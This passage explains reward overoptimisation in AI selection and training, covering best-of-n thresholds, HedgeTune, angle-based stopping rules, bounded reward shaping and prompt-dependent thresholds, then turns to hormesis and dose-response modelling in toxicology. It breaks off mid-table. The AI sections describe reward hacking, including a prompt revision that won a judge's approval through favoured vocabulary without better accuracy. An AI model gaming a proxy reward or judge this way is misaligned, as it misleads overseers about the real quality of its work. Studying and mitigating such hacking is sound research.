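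Soft selection makes a large pool much less dangerous. With $\lambda = 10$ and a thousand candidates, the average true reward is about 0.81 instead of 0.09, because the top-scoring answers are no longer always chosen. But $\lambda$ has its own hacking threshold, so the developer still has to set it correctly.

### When there is only one turning point

If a developer knew that the true reward could change direction at most once during optimisation, they could stop when it began to fall, without wondering whether it would recover later.

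Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. It says that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, for any true reward that is bounded. The theorem has two conditions on the selection method. Greater strength must always shift probability towards higher proxy rewards, and the relative change in an answer's probability must increase with its proxy reward. Best-of-$n$ meets both. If $n$ rises slightly, the logarithm of the density at percentile $x$ changes at the rate

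$$\psi(x, n) = \frac{1}{n} + \ln x$$

This is negative below $x = e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it. At $n = 10$ the sign changes at 0.905, so a slight increase in $n$ shifts probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it.

The proof relies on this single crossing to guarantee a single turning point, but the dividing line moves as $n$ grows, and the mathematical result behind the proof applies only to a fixed function. The theorem is too broad. Suppose, for example, that the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half of proxy scores and for those between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of best-of-$n$ is then $0.5^n + 0.95^n - 0.9^n$, which is 0.55 at $n = 1$, falls to 0.21 at $n = 5$, rises to 0.26 at $n = 13$ and then falls towards zero.

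*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for the best-of-$n$ curve, which shows average true reward against $n$, to have at most one peak. The condition is that the average true reward of answers, plotted against their proxy percentile, rises to a single peak and then falls. This is enough because the best-of-$n$ curve can't have more turning points than that plot.

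An extra candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than the $n$ already drawn. The chance that it moves the selection from below percentile $u$ to above it is $u^n(1-u)$. As $n$ grows, these jumps happen closer to the top. If the true reward falls near the top, the falling part of the plot therefore counts for more, relative to the rising part, with each added candidate. Once another candidate does harm on average, every later one does too, so the developer can stop at the first $n$ where adding a candidate no longer helps.

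The plot for $x - x^{99}$ has one peak, so the rule works there. In the counterexample, the plot and the curve both turn twice. Real reward models probably have smoother plots than the counterexample, but a developer should look at the plot before relying on the rule.

### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune for finding the hacking threshold. It searches for the strength at which the slope of the true reward is zero.

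1. Collect a sample of answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward for each.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile in the sample. This makes the proxy uniform, as in the example.
3. Estimate the slope at a given strength. For best-of-$n$, the slope has the same sign as $\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du$, where $r(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$, and a sum over the sample approximates the integral.
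4. Search for the strength at which the slope is zero, for instance by halving an interval, and round it to a whole number of candidates.

In the example, the slope is 0.019 at $n = 5$ and −0.005 at $n = 20$, so the threshold lies between these two values of $n$. Repeatedly halving that interval gives $n = 9.95$, which rounds to 10.

A zero slope can also mark a trough. In the counterexample, HedgeTune could return 5 or 13, and both are worse than not selecting at all. A developer can avoid this by calculating the whole curve. Gui and colleagues point out that one labelled pool of answers is enough to estimate the average true reward for every $n$ up to the size of the pool.

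Khalaf and colleagues first tested their approach on a proxy reward that they had deliberately made faulty. They had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy matched the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where the researchers reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ with roughly 50 or more candidates.

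A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger one, which again served as the true reward. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimisation was worse when the proxies had less training data or when a quarter of the comparisons were mislabelled. In those cases, well-tuned soft selection reached the same peak as best-of-$n$ and stayed near it. With some proxies, selection made the answers worse from the start, so it was best to generate only one candidate. In other runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly at high $n$, so anyone who stopped at the first decline would have missed the later rise.

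The main difficulty is collecting the sample of true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest doing this once, using a stronger model or a reward model that would be too expensive to run on every answer. That model's scores then determine where the peak is, so if it scores confident, padded answers too highly, as the proxy does, HedgeTune will find a threshold that is too high.

### Stopping with only a bound on the error

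*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for cases where nobody can measure the true reward during optimisation, but the developer has some idea of how far the proxy might be from it.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of policies, and the difference between two reward functions can be measured as an angle. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same way. Because some combinations of frequencies are impossible, the possible policies fill only part of the space, a shape with flat sides.

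Training moves the policy in the direction that increases the proxy reward. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that increases the true reward, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches the boundary of the set of achievable policies, it can only move along that boundary, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose an office agent finishes $a$ reports a day (at most one) and sends $b$ status updates (at most three). The proxy reward is $2a + b$. The true reward is $2a - b$, because every update interrupts someone. The angle between the two reward vectors is 53 degrees.

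| Stage | Reports | Updates | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit on reports | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| End of training | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

The proxy reward alone contains a clue that something has changed. On the first stretch it rises by 2.24 for each unit of distance the policy moves, and on the second by only 1. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule. If the angle is at most $\theta$, stop as soon as

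$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{fastest possible gain}$$

To see why, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the policy's movement and the proxy's direction. The gain is $\cos\varphi$ times the fastest possible gain. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is a further $\theta$ beyond the proxy's, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the policy's movement. The true reward then starts to fall when $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. If $\theta$ is bounded at 53 degrees, the office agent must stop when the gain drops below $0.8 \times 2.24 = 1.79$. It stops at the limit on reports and keeps its true reward of 1.5.

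The rule protects against every true reward within the angle, so it can stop training much too early. If updates were useful and the true reward were $2a + 0.5b$, full training would earn 3.5, but an agent with the same bound would stop at 2.25. An overconfident bound is worse. A developer who put the angle at no more than 20 degrees would let the agent continue as long as the gain was above 0.76. If the real angle were 53 degrees, the agent would continue until the true reward fell to −1.

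Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. Under ordinary training, true reward fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Since most runs had no fall to prevent, the rule makes sense mainly when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

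The rule is still hard to apply in practice. It requires the frequencies of all actions in all situations, which a developer can only approximate in a large environment. It also requires the angle, and the most direct way to estimate that is to have experts judge the true reward of some policies. The developer therefore still needs true-reward data, although perhaps less than HedgeTune requires.

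### Changing the reward instead of the stopping point

In reinforcement learning, the developer often uses a KL penalty to control how strongly the policy is optimised. With penalty $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If the proxy overrates an answer by 1, the error multiplies that answer's weight before rescaling by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. This fits the finding by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that the reward lost by using a proxy grows exponentially as its errors grow or the penalty weakens. They also prove that averaging several reward models reduces the loss, provided the models don't share the same errors.

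Bounded reward shaping limits the size of $r$ itself. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu and colleagues (2025) subtract a reference answer's score from each answer's score and apply the logistic function $\sigma$ to the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the probability that someone would prefer the answer to the reference. An answer that scores 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 50 points above it gets almost exactly 1, so an extreme exploit earns very little extra reward.

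Bounding the reward also caps how far the policy can move. If $r$ lies between 0 and 1, the best policy can make no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before, which is the same kind of limit that a quantilizer has. But the transformed reward ranks answers as the original did, so it doesn't change best-of-$n$, which depends only on the ranking. A policy with a weak penalty will also still drift towards the answers that the proxy overrates.

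A reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. Behaviour-supported regularization, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, models the distribution of that data and, during reinforcement learning, lowers the estimated value of answers that fall outside it. It leaves the values of familiar answers unchanged. This should help with the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but it can't help with errors on familiar ones.

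*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a small calculation to show how much it matters which answers a proxy overrates. There are five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 0.9, and the average before any optimisation is 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor answers that make up 4% of the base distribution. The other overrates a worthless answer that makes up half of the distribution. The paper compares best-of-$n$ with simple mathematical stand-ins for training a model's weights and for rewriting its prompt.

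| Method | Rare answers overrated: highest true reward | Rare answers overrated: at full strength | Common answer overrated: at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-$n$, up to 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When errors are rare, there is a good place to stop, and for best-of-$n$ it is eight candidates. The prompt looks safest because the paper's stand-in for it can't concentrate entirely on the worst answer. When errors are common, best-of-$n$ does harm from the second candidate on, and the prompt offers hardly any protection. The ranking of the methods at full strength also depends on how far the paper pushes each one, so it provides little evidence about real training or real prompts.

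The paper includes one case from a production system. An automatic revision to a prompt raised a judge's approval of the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly because the system adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. Its precision in identifying defects did not change. The revised prompt applies to every later input, whereas a bad choice by best-of-$n$ affects a single answer.

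### A threshold that moves

A threshold measured on one set of prompts may be wrong for another. Suppose half of a system's prompts are easy to exploit, with a true reward of $x - x^{16}$, and the other half need a long search, with a true reward of $x^{100} - x^{1600}$.

| $n$ | Easily exploited prompts | Prompts that need a long search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
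| 400 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Each group has a single peak, but the average has two, with a dip between them. No single $n$ gives more than 0.32, while choosing $n$ separately for each group would give 0.60. Gui and colleagues warn that averaging over prompts can create extra turning points like this, and recommend checking groups of prompts separately.

Their experiments also show how much a threshold can depend on details. They used the same answers throughout, 256 from one language model for each of 500 mathematics problems. When a reward model called Tulu was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and did not fall by a statistically significant amount afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had dropped by 6 percentage points by 256. When the question was masked but the usual conversation format was kept, accuracy peaked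 at 96 candidates and again did not fall significantly. The change of format may therefore have caused the earlier drop, which the missing question does not fully explain.

Such failures were uncommon in a broader test of 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 candidates. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, all of which involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and then fell by 6 points. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, selecting by score made the programs worse from the start, by 8 to 17 points at 32 candidates.

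Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose a maximum $n$ wherever the top answers looked bad, and the other half to test it. The caps raised accuracy by about 9 points in the six bad combinations and by less than 1 point overall. Soft selection did about as well. A simpler measure, how often a reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, was nearly as good as the top scores at predicting which caps would help. A team that already measures this would gain little extra warning from examining the top scores, although they also show at which $n$ the problem begins.

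Choosing a threshold for every prompt would require labelled answers for every prompt. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, try to do without labels. They assume that the scores of correct and wrong answers to a problem follow two normal distributions. Correct answers score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best correct one. This happens at roughly

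$$n^\star = e^{D^2/(2S^2)}$$

where $D$ is the gap between the two average scores and $S$ is the gap between the two standard deviations. If the averages differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.5 instead, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore move the stopping point by a factor of several hundred.

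Their program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the higher one as belonging to the correct answers, and stops once it has drawn at least 32 candidates and passed the estimated $n^\star$. The researchers tested it on 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. With a reward model especially prone to overoptimisation, early stopping beat best-of-$n$ on the problems where accuracy would have fallen, and it needed far fewer answers. It brought no improvement on the problems where accuracy kept rising.

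The method depends on the higher-scoring group being the correct one. This was probably often false for the three reward models that made code worse from the start. The program would have had no way to detect the mistake from the scores, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" would leave every score unchanged.

### How far the true reward can fall

Knowing where the true reward peaks isn't enough to know how far it falls beyond that point. Changing the true reward in the earlier example to $x - 1000x^{121000}$ makes the proxy almost perfect, except for a tiny fraction of answers at the very top that are disastrous.

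| $n$ | True reward $x - x^{99}$ | True reward $x - 1000x^{121000}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 99 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | −7.2 |
| 1 million | 0.00 | −891 |

Both curves have a single peak, at ten candidates and almost the same height. A developer who used 1,000 candidates by mistake would lose the benefit of selection with the first system and suffer a serious loss with the second. If the catastrophe threshold were −5, only the second system could cross it.

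As with a quantilizer, the expected loss from disastrous answers is at most $n$ times its ordinary average. Here that average is 0.008, so the bound is about 8 at $n = 1{,}000$. But the average comes almost entirely from answers too rare to appear in a modest sample.

The same problem affects the peak. Only about one answer in 17,500 loses more than 1 unit, so 94% of calibration samples of 1,000 answers would contain no such answer. In those samples, the true reward would appear to rise with the proxy all the way to the top, and HedgeTune would find no stopping point. Gui and colleagues point out more generally that a pool of answers can't show that selection is safe with more candidates than the pool contains.

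## Dose-response curves and hormesis

Since the nineteenth century, toxicologists and pharmacologists have studied responses that change direction as the dose increases. They usually give several groups of animals, plants or cells different doses of a substance, then compare a response such as weight or root length with that of an untreated control group. A higher response isn't necessarily better, since a substance that makes cells divide faster might heal a wound but might also make a tumour grow.

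### The Hill curve

Most dose-response curves go in only one direction. In 1910 Archibald Hill worked out an equation for how haemoglobin binds oxygen, according to *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* (2026), and pharmacologists still use it for drugs:

$$E(x) = E_{\max}\,\frac{x^n}{x^n + EC_{50}^{\,n}}$$

Here $x$ is the dose, $E_{\max}$ is the largest possible effect, and $EC_{50}$ is the dose that produces half of it. The Hill coefficient $n$ sets the steepness of the curve. Raising the effect from 10% to 90% of its maximum takes an 81-fold increase in dose if $n$ is 1, but only a threefold increase if $n$ is 4.

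Steepness also determines the effect of very low doses. Suppose $EC_{50}$ is 100. With $n = 1$, a dose of 1 produces about 1% of the maximum effect, and halving the dose roughly halves the effect. With $n = 4$, the same dose produces a hundred-millionth of the maximum, which is too small for any experiment to distinguish from zero.

### Thresholds and straight lines

Regulators have traditionally chosen between two simpler models of the effects of low doses. In the threshold model, a substance does no harm until the dose passes a certain level. In the linear no-threshold model, extra risk is proportional to dose down to zero. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in its 2012 guidance on benchmark doses that regulators generally assumed a threshold for most kinds of harm but used the linear no-threshold model for cancer, partly because a single mutation could in theory start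 a tumour.

The choice between a straight line and a threshold matters because people usually encounter much lower doses than laboratory animals do. Suppose a dose of 50 causes cancer in an extra 10% of animals. If the line is straight, a dose of 0.5 causes it in an extra 0.1%, or 1,000 people in a million. If there is a threshold at 5, a dose of 0.5 causes no cancers. Testing that dose on 50 animals wouldn't show which is right, because even the straight line predicts only 0.05 extra cancers.

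Neither model allows for a low dose that does good. Hormesis does, because low and high doses have opposite effects.

### How two curves make a peak

A substance can have two effects that each follow an ordinary Hill curve and still produce an inverted U. Suppose its benefit can reach 100 and is half complete at a dose of 1, while its harm can reach 200 but is half complete only at a dose of 10. With $n = 1$ for both, the net effect is

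$$N(x) = \frac{100x}{x+1} - \frac{200x}{x+10}$$

| Dose | Benefit | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 1.6 | 62 | 28 | 34 |
| 3 | 75 | 46 | 29 |
| 8 | 89 | 89 | 0 |
| 100 | 99 | 182 | −83 |

The benefit exceeds the harm at first because it takes effect at smaller doses, but the harm eventually overtakes it because its maximum is larger. The net effect peaks at a dose of about 1.6, and the harm limit is 8. If the harm could reach only 100, the net effect would fall back towards zero at high doses but never go below it, so there would be no harm limit. If the harm could reach 200 and also reached half its maximum at a dose of 1, the substance would be harmful at every dose.

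Biologists use such pairs of curves to describe real systems. *Multi-phasic bi-directional chemotactic responses of the growth cone* models an activator and an inhibitor that respond to calcium in the tip of a growing nerve fibre. In one of its examples, the activator reaches half strength at a tenth of the calcium concentration the inhibitor needs.

In *An automated fitting procedure and software for dose-response curves with multiphasic features* (2015), Di Veroli, Fornari and colleagues multiply the curves instead of adding them because they assume the underlying processes act independently. If one process raises cell growth to 1.5 times the control level and another cuts it to 0.8 times, the combined growth is 1.2 times the control level.

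### Two formulas for hormesis

Researchers often don't know which processes are at work, so they use formulas that describe only the overall shape. Brain and Cousens published the best-known one in 1989. In the notation of Ritz, in *The Brain-Cousens hormesis models*, it is equivalent to

$$y = c + \frac{d - c + fx}{1 + (x/e)^b}$$

- $d$ is the response of the control group, and $c$ is the level that the response approaches at very high doses.
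- $f$ is the rate at which the first small doses raise the response. If $f$ is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary S-shaped curve that falls from $d$ to $c$.
- $b$ controls how steeply the response falls after the peak.
- $e$ helps to set where the fall happens. Without hormesis, it equals the $ED_{50}$, the dose at which the response is halfway between $d$ and $c$. With hormesis, the $ED_{50}$ is higher than $e$.

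The formula works only if $b$ is greater than 1. At high doses the numerator grows in proportion to $x$, so the denominator has to grow faster to bring the response down. If $b$ were exactly 1, the response would level off at $c + fe$ instead of falling to $c$.

Cedergreen, Ritz and Streibig replaced $fx$ with a term that levels off. Ritz, in *The Cedergreen-Ritz-Streibig model*, gives the formula as

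$$y = c + \frac{d - c + f\exp(-1/x^{\alpha})}{1 + (x/e)^b}$$

Here $f$ is an upper limit on the stimulation, but the rise is smaller than $f$ because inhibition begins before stimulation is complete. The extra parameter $\alpha$ controls how abruptly the stimulation begins. At a dose of 0.1, the stimulation term reaches 17% of $f$ if $\alpha$ is 0.25, but only 0.005% if $\alpha$ is 1. The exponential makes the formula depend on the unit of dose, so a value of $\alpha$ that suits milligrams may not suit micrograms.

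The table shows the Brain-Cousens curve at five doses, with $c = 0$, $d = 100$, $b = 2$, $e = 10$ and $f = 15$. The last column shows a Cedergreen curve with the same $b$, $c$ and $d$, but $e = 20$, $f = 60$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| Dose | $100 + 15x$ | $1 + (x/10)^2$ | Brain-Cousens response | Cedergreen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 1.01 | 114 | 122 |
| 5 | 175 | 1.25 | 140 | 140 |
| 15 | 325 | 3.25 | 100 | 100 |
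| 33 | 595 | 11.89 | 50 | 43 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 101 | 16 | 6 |

The Brain-Cousens curve rises from a response of 100 to a peak at a dose of 5.4, falls back to 100 at a dose of 15, and then continues down towards zero. The Cedergreen curve has almost the same values at doses of 5 and 15, but it peaks at a dose of 4.1.

The two formulas' estimates can differ much more on real data. Belz and Piepho (2012), in *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies*, applied both formulas to 23 sets of plant data. Their estimates of important doses differed by at most 26% when both formulas described the data well, but by as much as 1,768% when one described the data poorly.

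### The peak, the return to control and the NOAEL

The dose of maximum stimulation, $M$, is the dose at which the response is highest. The limiting dose for stimulation (LDS) is the highest dose at which the response is back at the control level. *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships* (Abbaraju, Robinson and Weiser, 2023) defines both for curves like the Brain-Cousens example. In that example, $M$ is 5.4 and the LDS is 15. If a higher response is better, $M$ is the peak and the LDS is the harm limit.

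Safety studies usually report the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which is the highest tested dose at which the researchers found no statistically significant adverse effect. The lowest tested dose with such an effect is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL). Because the NOAEL has to be one of the tested doses, it depends on which doses the researchers chose as well as on the substance.

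Suppose three teams study the substance in the example, and any response below 100 is harmful. At a dose of 20, the true response is 80, a drop that a large study would detect but a small one might miss.

| Doses tested | Size of groups | NOAEL | True LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 20, 50 | Small | 20 | 15 |
| 1, 5, 20, 50 | Large | 5 | 15 |
| 1, 10, 20, 50 | Large | 10 | 15 |

The NOAEL is above the harm limit in one study and just below the peak in another, even though the curve is the same. An office that treated a NOAEL as the point where total value returns to zero could therefore seriously overestimate or underestimate that point.

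Small groups are particularly misleading. If none of 10 animals shows an adverse effect, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, based on the EPA's 95% upper limit. That limit is 17% for 20 animals and 7% for 50. In simulations and reanalyses of earlier experiments, doses that qualified as no-observed-adverse-effect levels (NOAELs) had an average rate of harm about 5% to 20% above the control rate.

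### The benchmark dose

The benchmark dose avoids some of these problems. Researchers choose a size of effect, called the benchmark response, and use a curve fitted to all the data to find the dose that produces it. In the Brain-Cousens example, the benchmark dose for a 10% fall below control is 17.3.

For outcomes that either happen or don't, researchers often use a 10% extra risk, which is measured only among subjects that would otherwise have been unaffected. If 20% of unexposed animals develop tumours, a 10% extra risk means that 28% of exposed animals do, because the substance causes tumours in a tenth of the remaining 80%.

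Regulators generally use the lower limit of the benchmark dose's 95% confidence interval. This rewards better studies, whereas the NOAEL can penalise them. In an example from *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* (2018), a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram has no significant effect in groups of 10 animals, so it is the NOAEL. With 50 animals per group and the same fraction affected, the effect becomes significant and the NOAEL drops to 50, but the lower limit on the benchmark dose rises because the larger study leaves less uncertainty.

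More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, reaffirmed the European Food Safety Authority's preference for benchmark doses over the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). One reason, which the UK's Committee on Toxicity explains in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (updated February 2026), is that the NOAEL effectively uses only the control group and one other group.

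A benchmark dose already produces the chosen harm, so it isn't the harm limit either. The EPA's method also assumes that the response does not ordinarily decrease as the dose rises. It can estimate the dose that causes a given amount of harm, but it isn't designed to find a lower, beneficial dose.

### How common is hormesis?

In the late 1880s the German pharmacologist Hugo Schulz found that many poisons stimulated yeast at low concentrations. Biologists introduced the word "hormesis" in 1943 to describe a similar effect of red cedar extracts on fungi. Edward Calabrese and Linda Baldwin later argued that hormesis is a general feature of biology and more common than the responses predicted by either model that regulators use.

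Their best-known evidence is a 2001 survey that screened 20,285 articles from three journals. They kept 668 dose-response relationships that could have revealed hormesis. Each had a control, at least two doses below the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) and at least one higher dose with a clear inhibitory effect. They classified 245 of these, or 37%, as hormetic.

An inverted-U relationship qualified if it had a statistically significant rise at or below the NOAEL, a rise whose error range did not overlap the control's, or at least three doses at or below the NOAEL with responses at least 10% above control.

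Paul Mushak, a toxicologist, argued that only the significance test was reliable. *Hormesis: A Brief Reply to an Advocate* (Mushak, 2010) puts the frequency at 74 out of 668, or 11%. Calabrese had already objected in *Hormesis: A Conversation with a Critic* (2009) that only 213 of the 668 relationships were tested for significance, so the proportion should be 74 out of 213, or 35%. Calabrese has the better case, because a relationship that nobody tested can't count as a failed test. But 35% is still the frequency among selected studies from three journals, so it is weak evidence of how often an untested chemical would show hormesis.

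Random variation in the control group is a more serious problem. Suppose a substance has no effect at three low doses, so the true response is 100 in every group. If the control group happens to measure 90, all three doses appear to raise the response by 11%, and the relationship meets the third criterion. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005) also point out in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* that a change from 3 affected animals in 20 to 2 in 20 counts as a 33% difference, even though it involves a single animal.

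Calabrese's strongest reply is based on nearly 1,800 responses to doses below the estimated threshold. If those doses had no effect, about half the responses should have been above the control, but those above outnumbered the others by 2.5 to 1. The responses were not all independent, because doses in the same experiment share a control group. Even so, low control readings would have to be much more common than high ones to explain such an imbalance.

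Other surveys give a range of frequencies:

- Mushak (2007), in *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships*, describes a search of toxicology articles behind an EPA database. Of 780 articles or responses, 93, or 12%, showed an adequate U or inverted U.
- Cedergreen, Ritz and Streibig (2005), in *Improved empirical models describing hormesis*, found significant hormesis in 18 of 51 plant dose-response curves. The Brain-Cousens formula detected none in the same data.
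- Di Veroli and colleagues analysed 11,650 curves from cancer cells exposed to drugs. About 20% fitted best with an initial stimulation, although the data were noisy and a poor estimate of the control can distort the apparent starting level.
- Calabrese reports evidence of hormesis in 128 of 409 growth curves from the US National Toxicology Program, or 31%. The evidence was weak in 98 of these, which leaves 7% with anything stronger.

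A large set of yeast experiments from the US National Cancer Institute has not settled the dispute. Calabrese found widespread hormesis in the data, but the statistician Kenny Crump reanalysed them using an estimate of variability about eight times as large, and the result was no longer significant. The original records are lost. Calabrese says the institute's researchers confirmed the method behind the first analysis, which supports that analysis but is weaker evidence than the records would be.

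### How large is the stimulation?

Calabrese and colleagues hold that the maximum response is typically only 30% to 60% above the control. *Hormesis: induction by Aloe vera extracts and individual constituents* repeated this figure in 2026 and added that stimulatory doses typically lie 10 to 20 times below the toxic threshold, but that the range can be over 1,000-fold in a few percent of examples.

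The measured height of the peak depends partly on the doses tested. According to *Hormesis: Path and Progression to Significance*, studies with only one dose below the threshold found an average maximum about 20% above control, probably because that dose often missed the peak. In the Brain-Cousens example, a study that tested only doses of 1 and 15 would find a rise of 14% instead of 40%.

Selection can have the opposite effect. A 5% rise is hard to distinguish from noise, so a collection of recognised cases will contain too few small rises. The rises that Cedergreen and colleagues measured ranged from 5% to 109%, a much wider range than the usual figure suggests.

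The percentage by which a response rises above the control depends on what counts as zero. If an instrument reads 0.20 for the control and 0.26 at the peak, the rise is 30%. If 0.05 of each reading is background signal, the true values are 0.15 and 0.21, and the rise is 40%. Abbaraju and colleagues recommend considering this correction before reporting the size of a hormetic effect. They also found that the inverted U disappeared when they used a low enough concentration of the molecule responding to the dose, so the peak depended on the whole system and not on the substance alone.

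### Good for one organ, bad for another

A real inverted U doesn't establish that a low dose is good for anyone. Thayer and colleagues give the example of cadmium, which proponents of hormesis had cited as a model hormetic substance. Rats given low doses had fewer testicular tumours, though the decrease was not statistically significant. Over the same dose range in the same study, prostate tumours increased significantly.

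Adding up different effects can create a curve that changes direction when none of its parts do. In a rat study of dioxin, some types of tumour became more common as the dose rose and others became less common. Calabrese added up all the tumours and found a U-shaped total. This is the same arithmetic as adding the two Hill curves, but those effects were on a common scale, and a liver tumour isn't necessarily as bad as a pituitary tumour. Thayer and colleagues add that researchers examined tissues from the low- and middle-dose groups less thoroughly, so they may have missed tumours there.

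Cook and Calabrese accept that stimulation and benefit are different, and say people should judge benefit separately. That answers the objection to the definition, but it also means surveys of stimulation can't show how often low doses improve health.

The evidence for hormesis in particular hazards is mixed. Mushak cites pooled studies of children that found no safe level of lead, and a stronger relationship with harm to the developing nervous system at low blood concentrations than at higher ones. This is nearly the opposite of hormesis. For radiation, a major US review in 2005 kept the linear no-threshold model and found the evidence for a beneficial effect "not compelling". The same year, French scientific academies expressed doubts about the linear model at low doses.

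Bondy (2023) gives radiation hormesis more credit in *The Hormesis Concept*. In one series of experiments, dogs that inhaled small amounts of plutonium developed fewer lung tumours than untreated dogs. Bondy also cites studies in which very low dose rates lengthened animals' lives. But he notes that recent work has often contradicted claims of protection and that controlled studies in mammals are scarce. Detecting a small benefit in people requires a very large study, and differences in smoking and other habits can easily make a benefit appear where there is none.

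### The argument over regulation

The dispute is heated partly because hormesis could justify weaker limits on pollution. Cook and Calabrese (2006), in *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, want regulators to take it into account. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2006), in *Hormesis: A New Religion?*, quote Cook and Calabrese's estimate that doing so would raise cancer risk values by about 100 to 200 times. Bondy notes that some prominent researchers in the field have received money from polluting industries. That funding is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't make their measurements wrong.

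Cook and Calabrese (2006) reply in *Hormesis Is Biology, Not Religion* that default assumptions, however well-intentioned, should not override data. This is a fair objection to ignoring a well-established benefit, but it doesn't justify assuming a benefit for a chemical that nobody has tested at low doses.

Even an established benefit would be hard to use in setting a limit for the public. On the Brain-Cousens curve, an adult who received the best dose of 5.4 would have a response of 140. Relative to body weight, children breathe about three times as much air as adults, so a child in the same place could receive a dose of 16 and have a response of 95, below the control level. The same could happen to an adult exposed to three chemicals that act in the same way, each at its best dose. With two such chemicals, the response would still be about 121.

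Thayer and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who finds that a pollutant is beneficial at a low dose should test it in clinical trials and seek approval for it as a drug. Doctors could then choose who receives it and adjust the dose, which nobody can do for a chemical in the air.

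## Estimating a peak and a harm limit from few observations

When testing harmful amounts would do too much damage, people have to estimate the peak and the harm limit from a few measurements, mostly at low amounts, and fill the gaps with assumptions. A doctor can't give patients dangerous doses to complete a dose-response curve, and an office can't break a series of printers to learn how many clips are too many. Direct testing is possible in some settings, such as toxicology experiments that give yeast lethal doses.

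### Fitting a quadratic

Suppose the office doesn't know that its value is $V(x) = 10x - x^2$. It can only measure the value of an order with a random error, whose standard deviation is 2. It measures five order sizes four times each, then fits a quadratic by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

$$\hat{V}(x) = b_0 + b_1x - b_2x^2$$

The fitted slope, $b_1 - 2b_2x$, is zero at the estimated peak, $\hat{p} = b_1/(2b_2)$. Because a quadratic's harm limit is twice its peak, the error in the estimated harm limit is twice the error in the estimated peak.

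If the order sizes are evenly spaced around a midpoint $m$, the standard error of the peak is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{1}{b_2}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{4} + (p - m)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b_2)}$$

where $s$ is the fitted slope at the midpoint.

| Orders tested | Var($s$) | Var($b_2$) | Distance from midpoint to peak | Standard error of peak |
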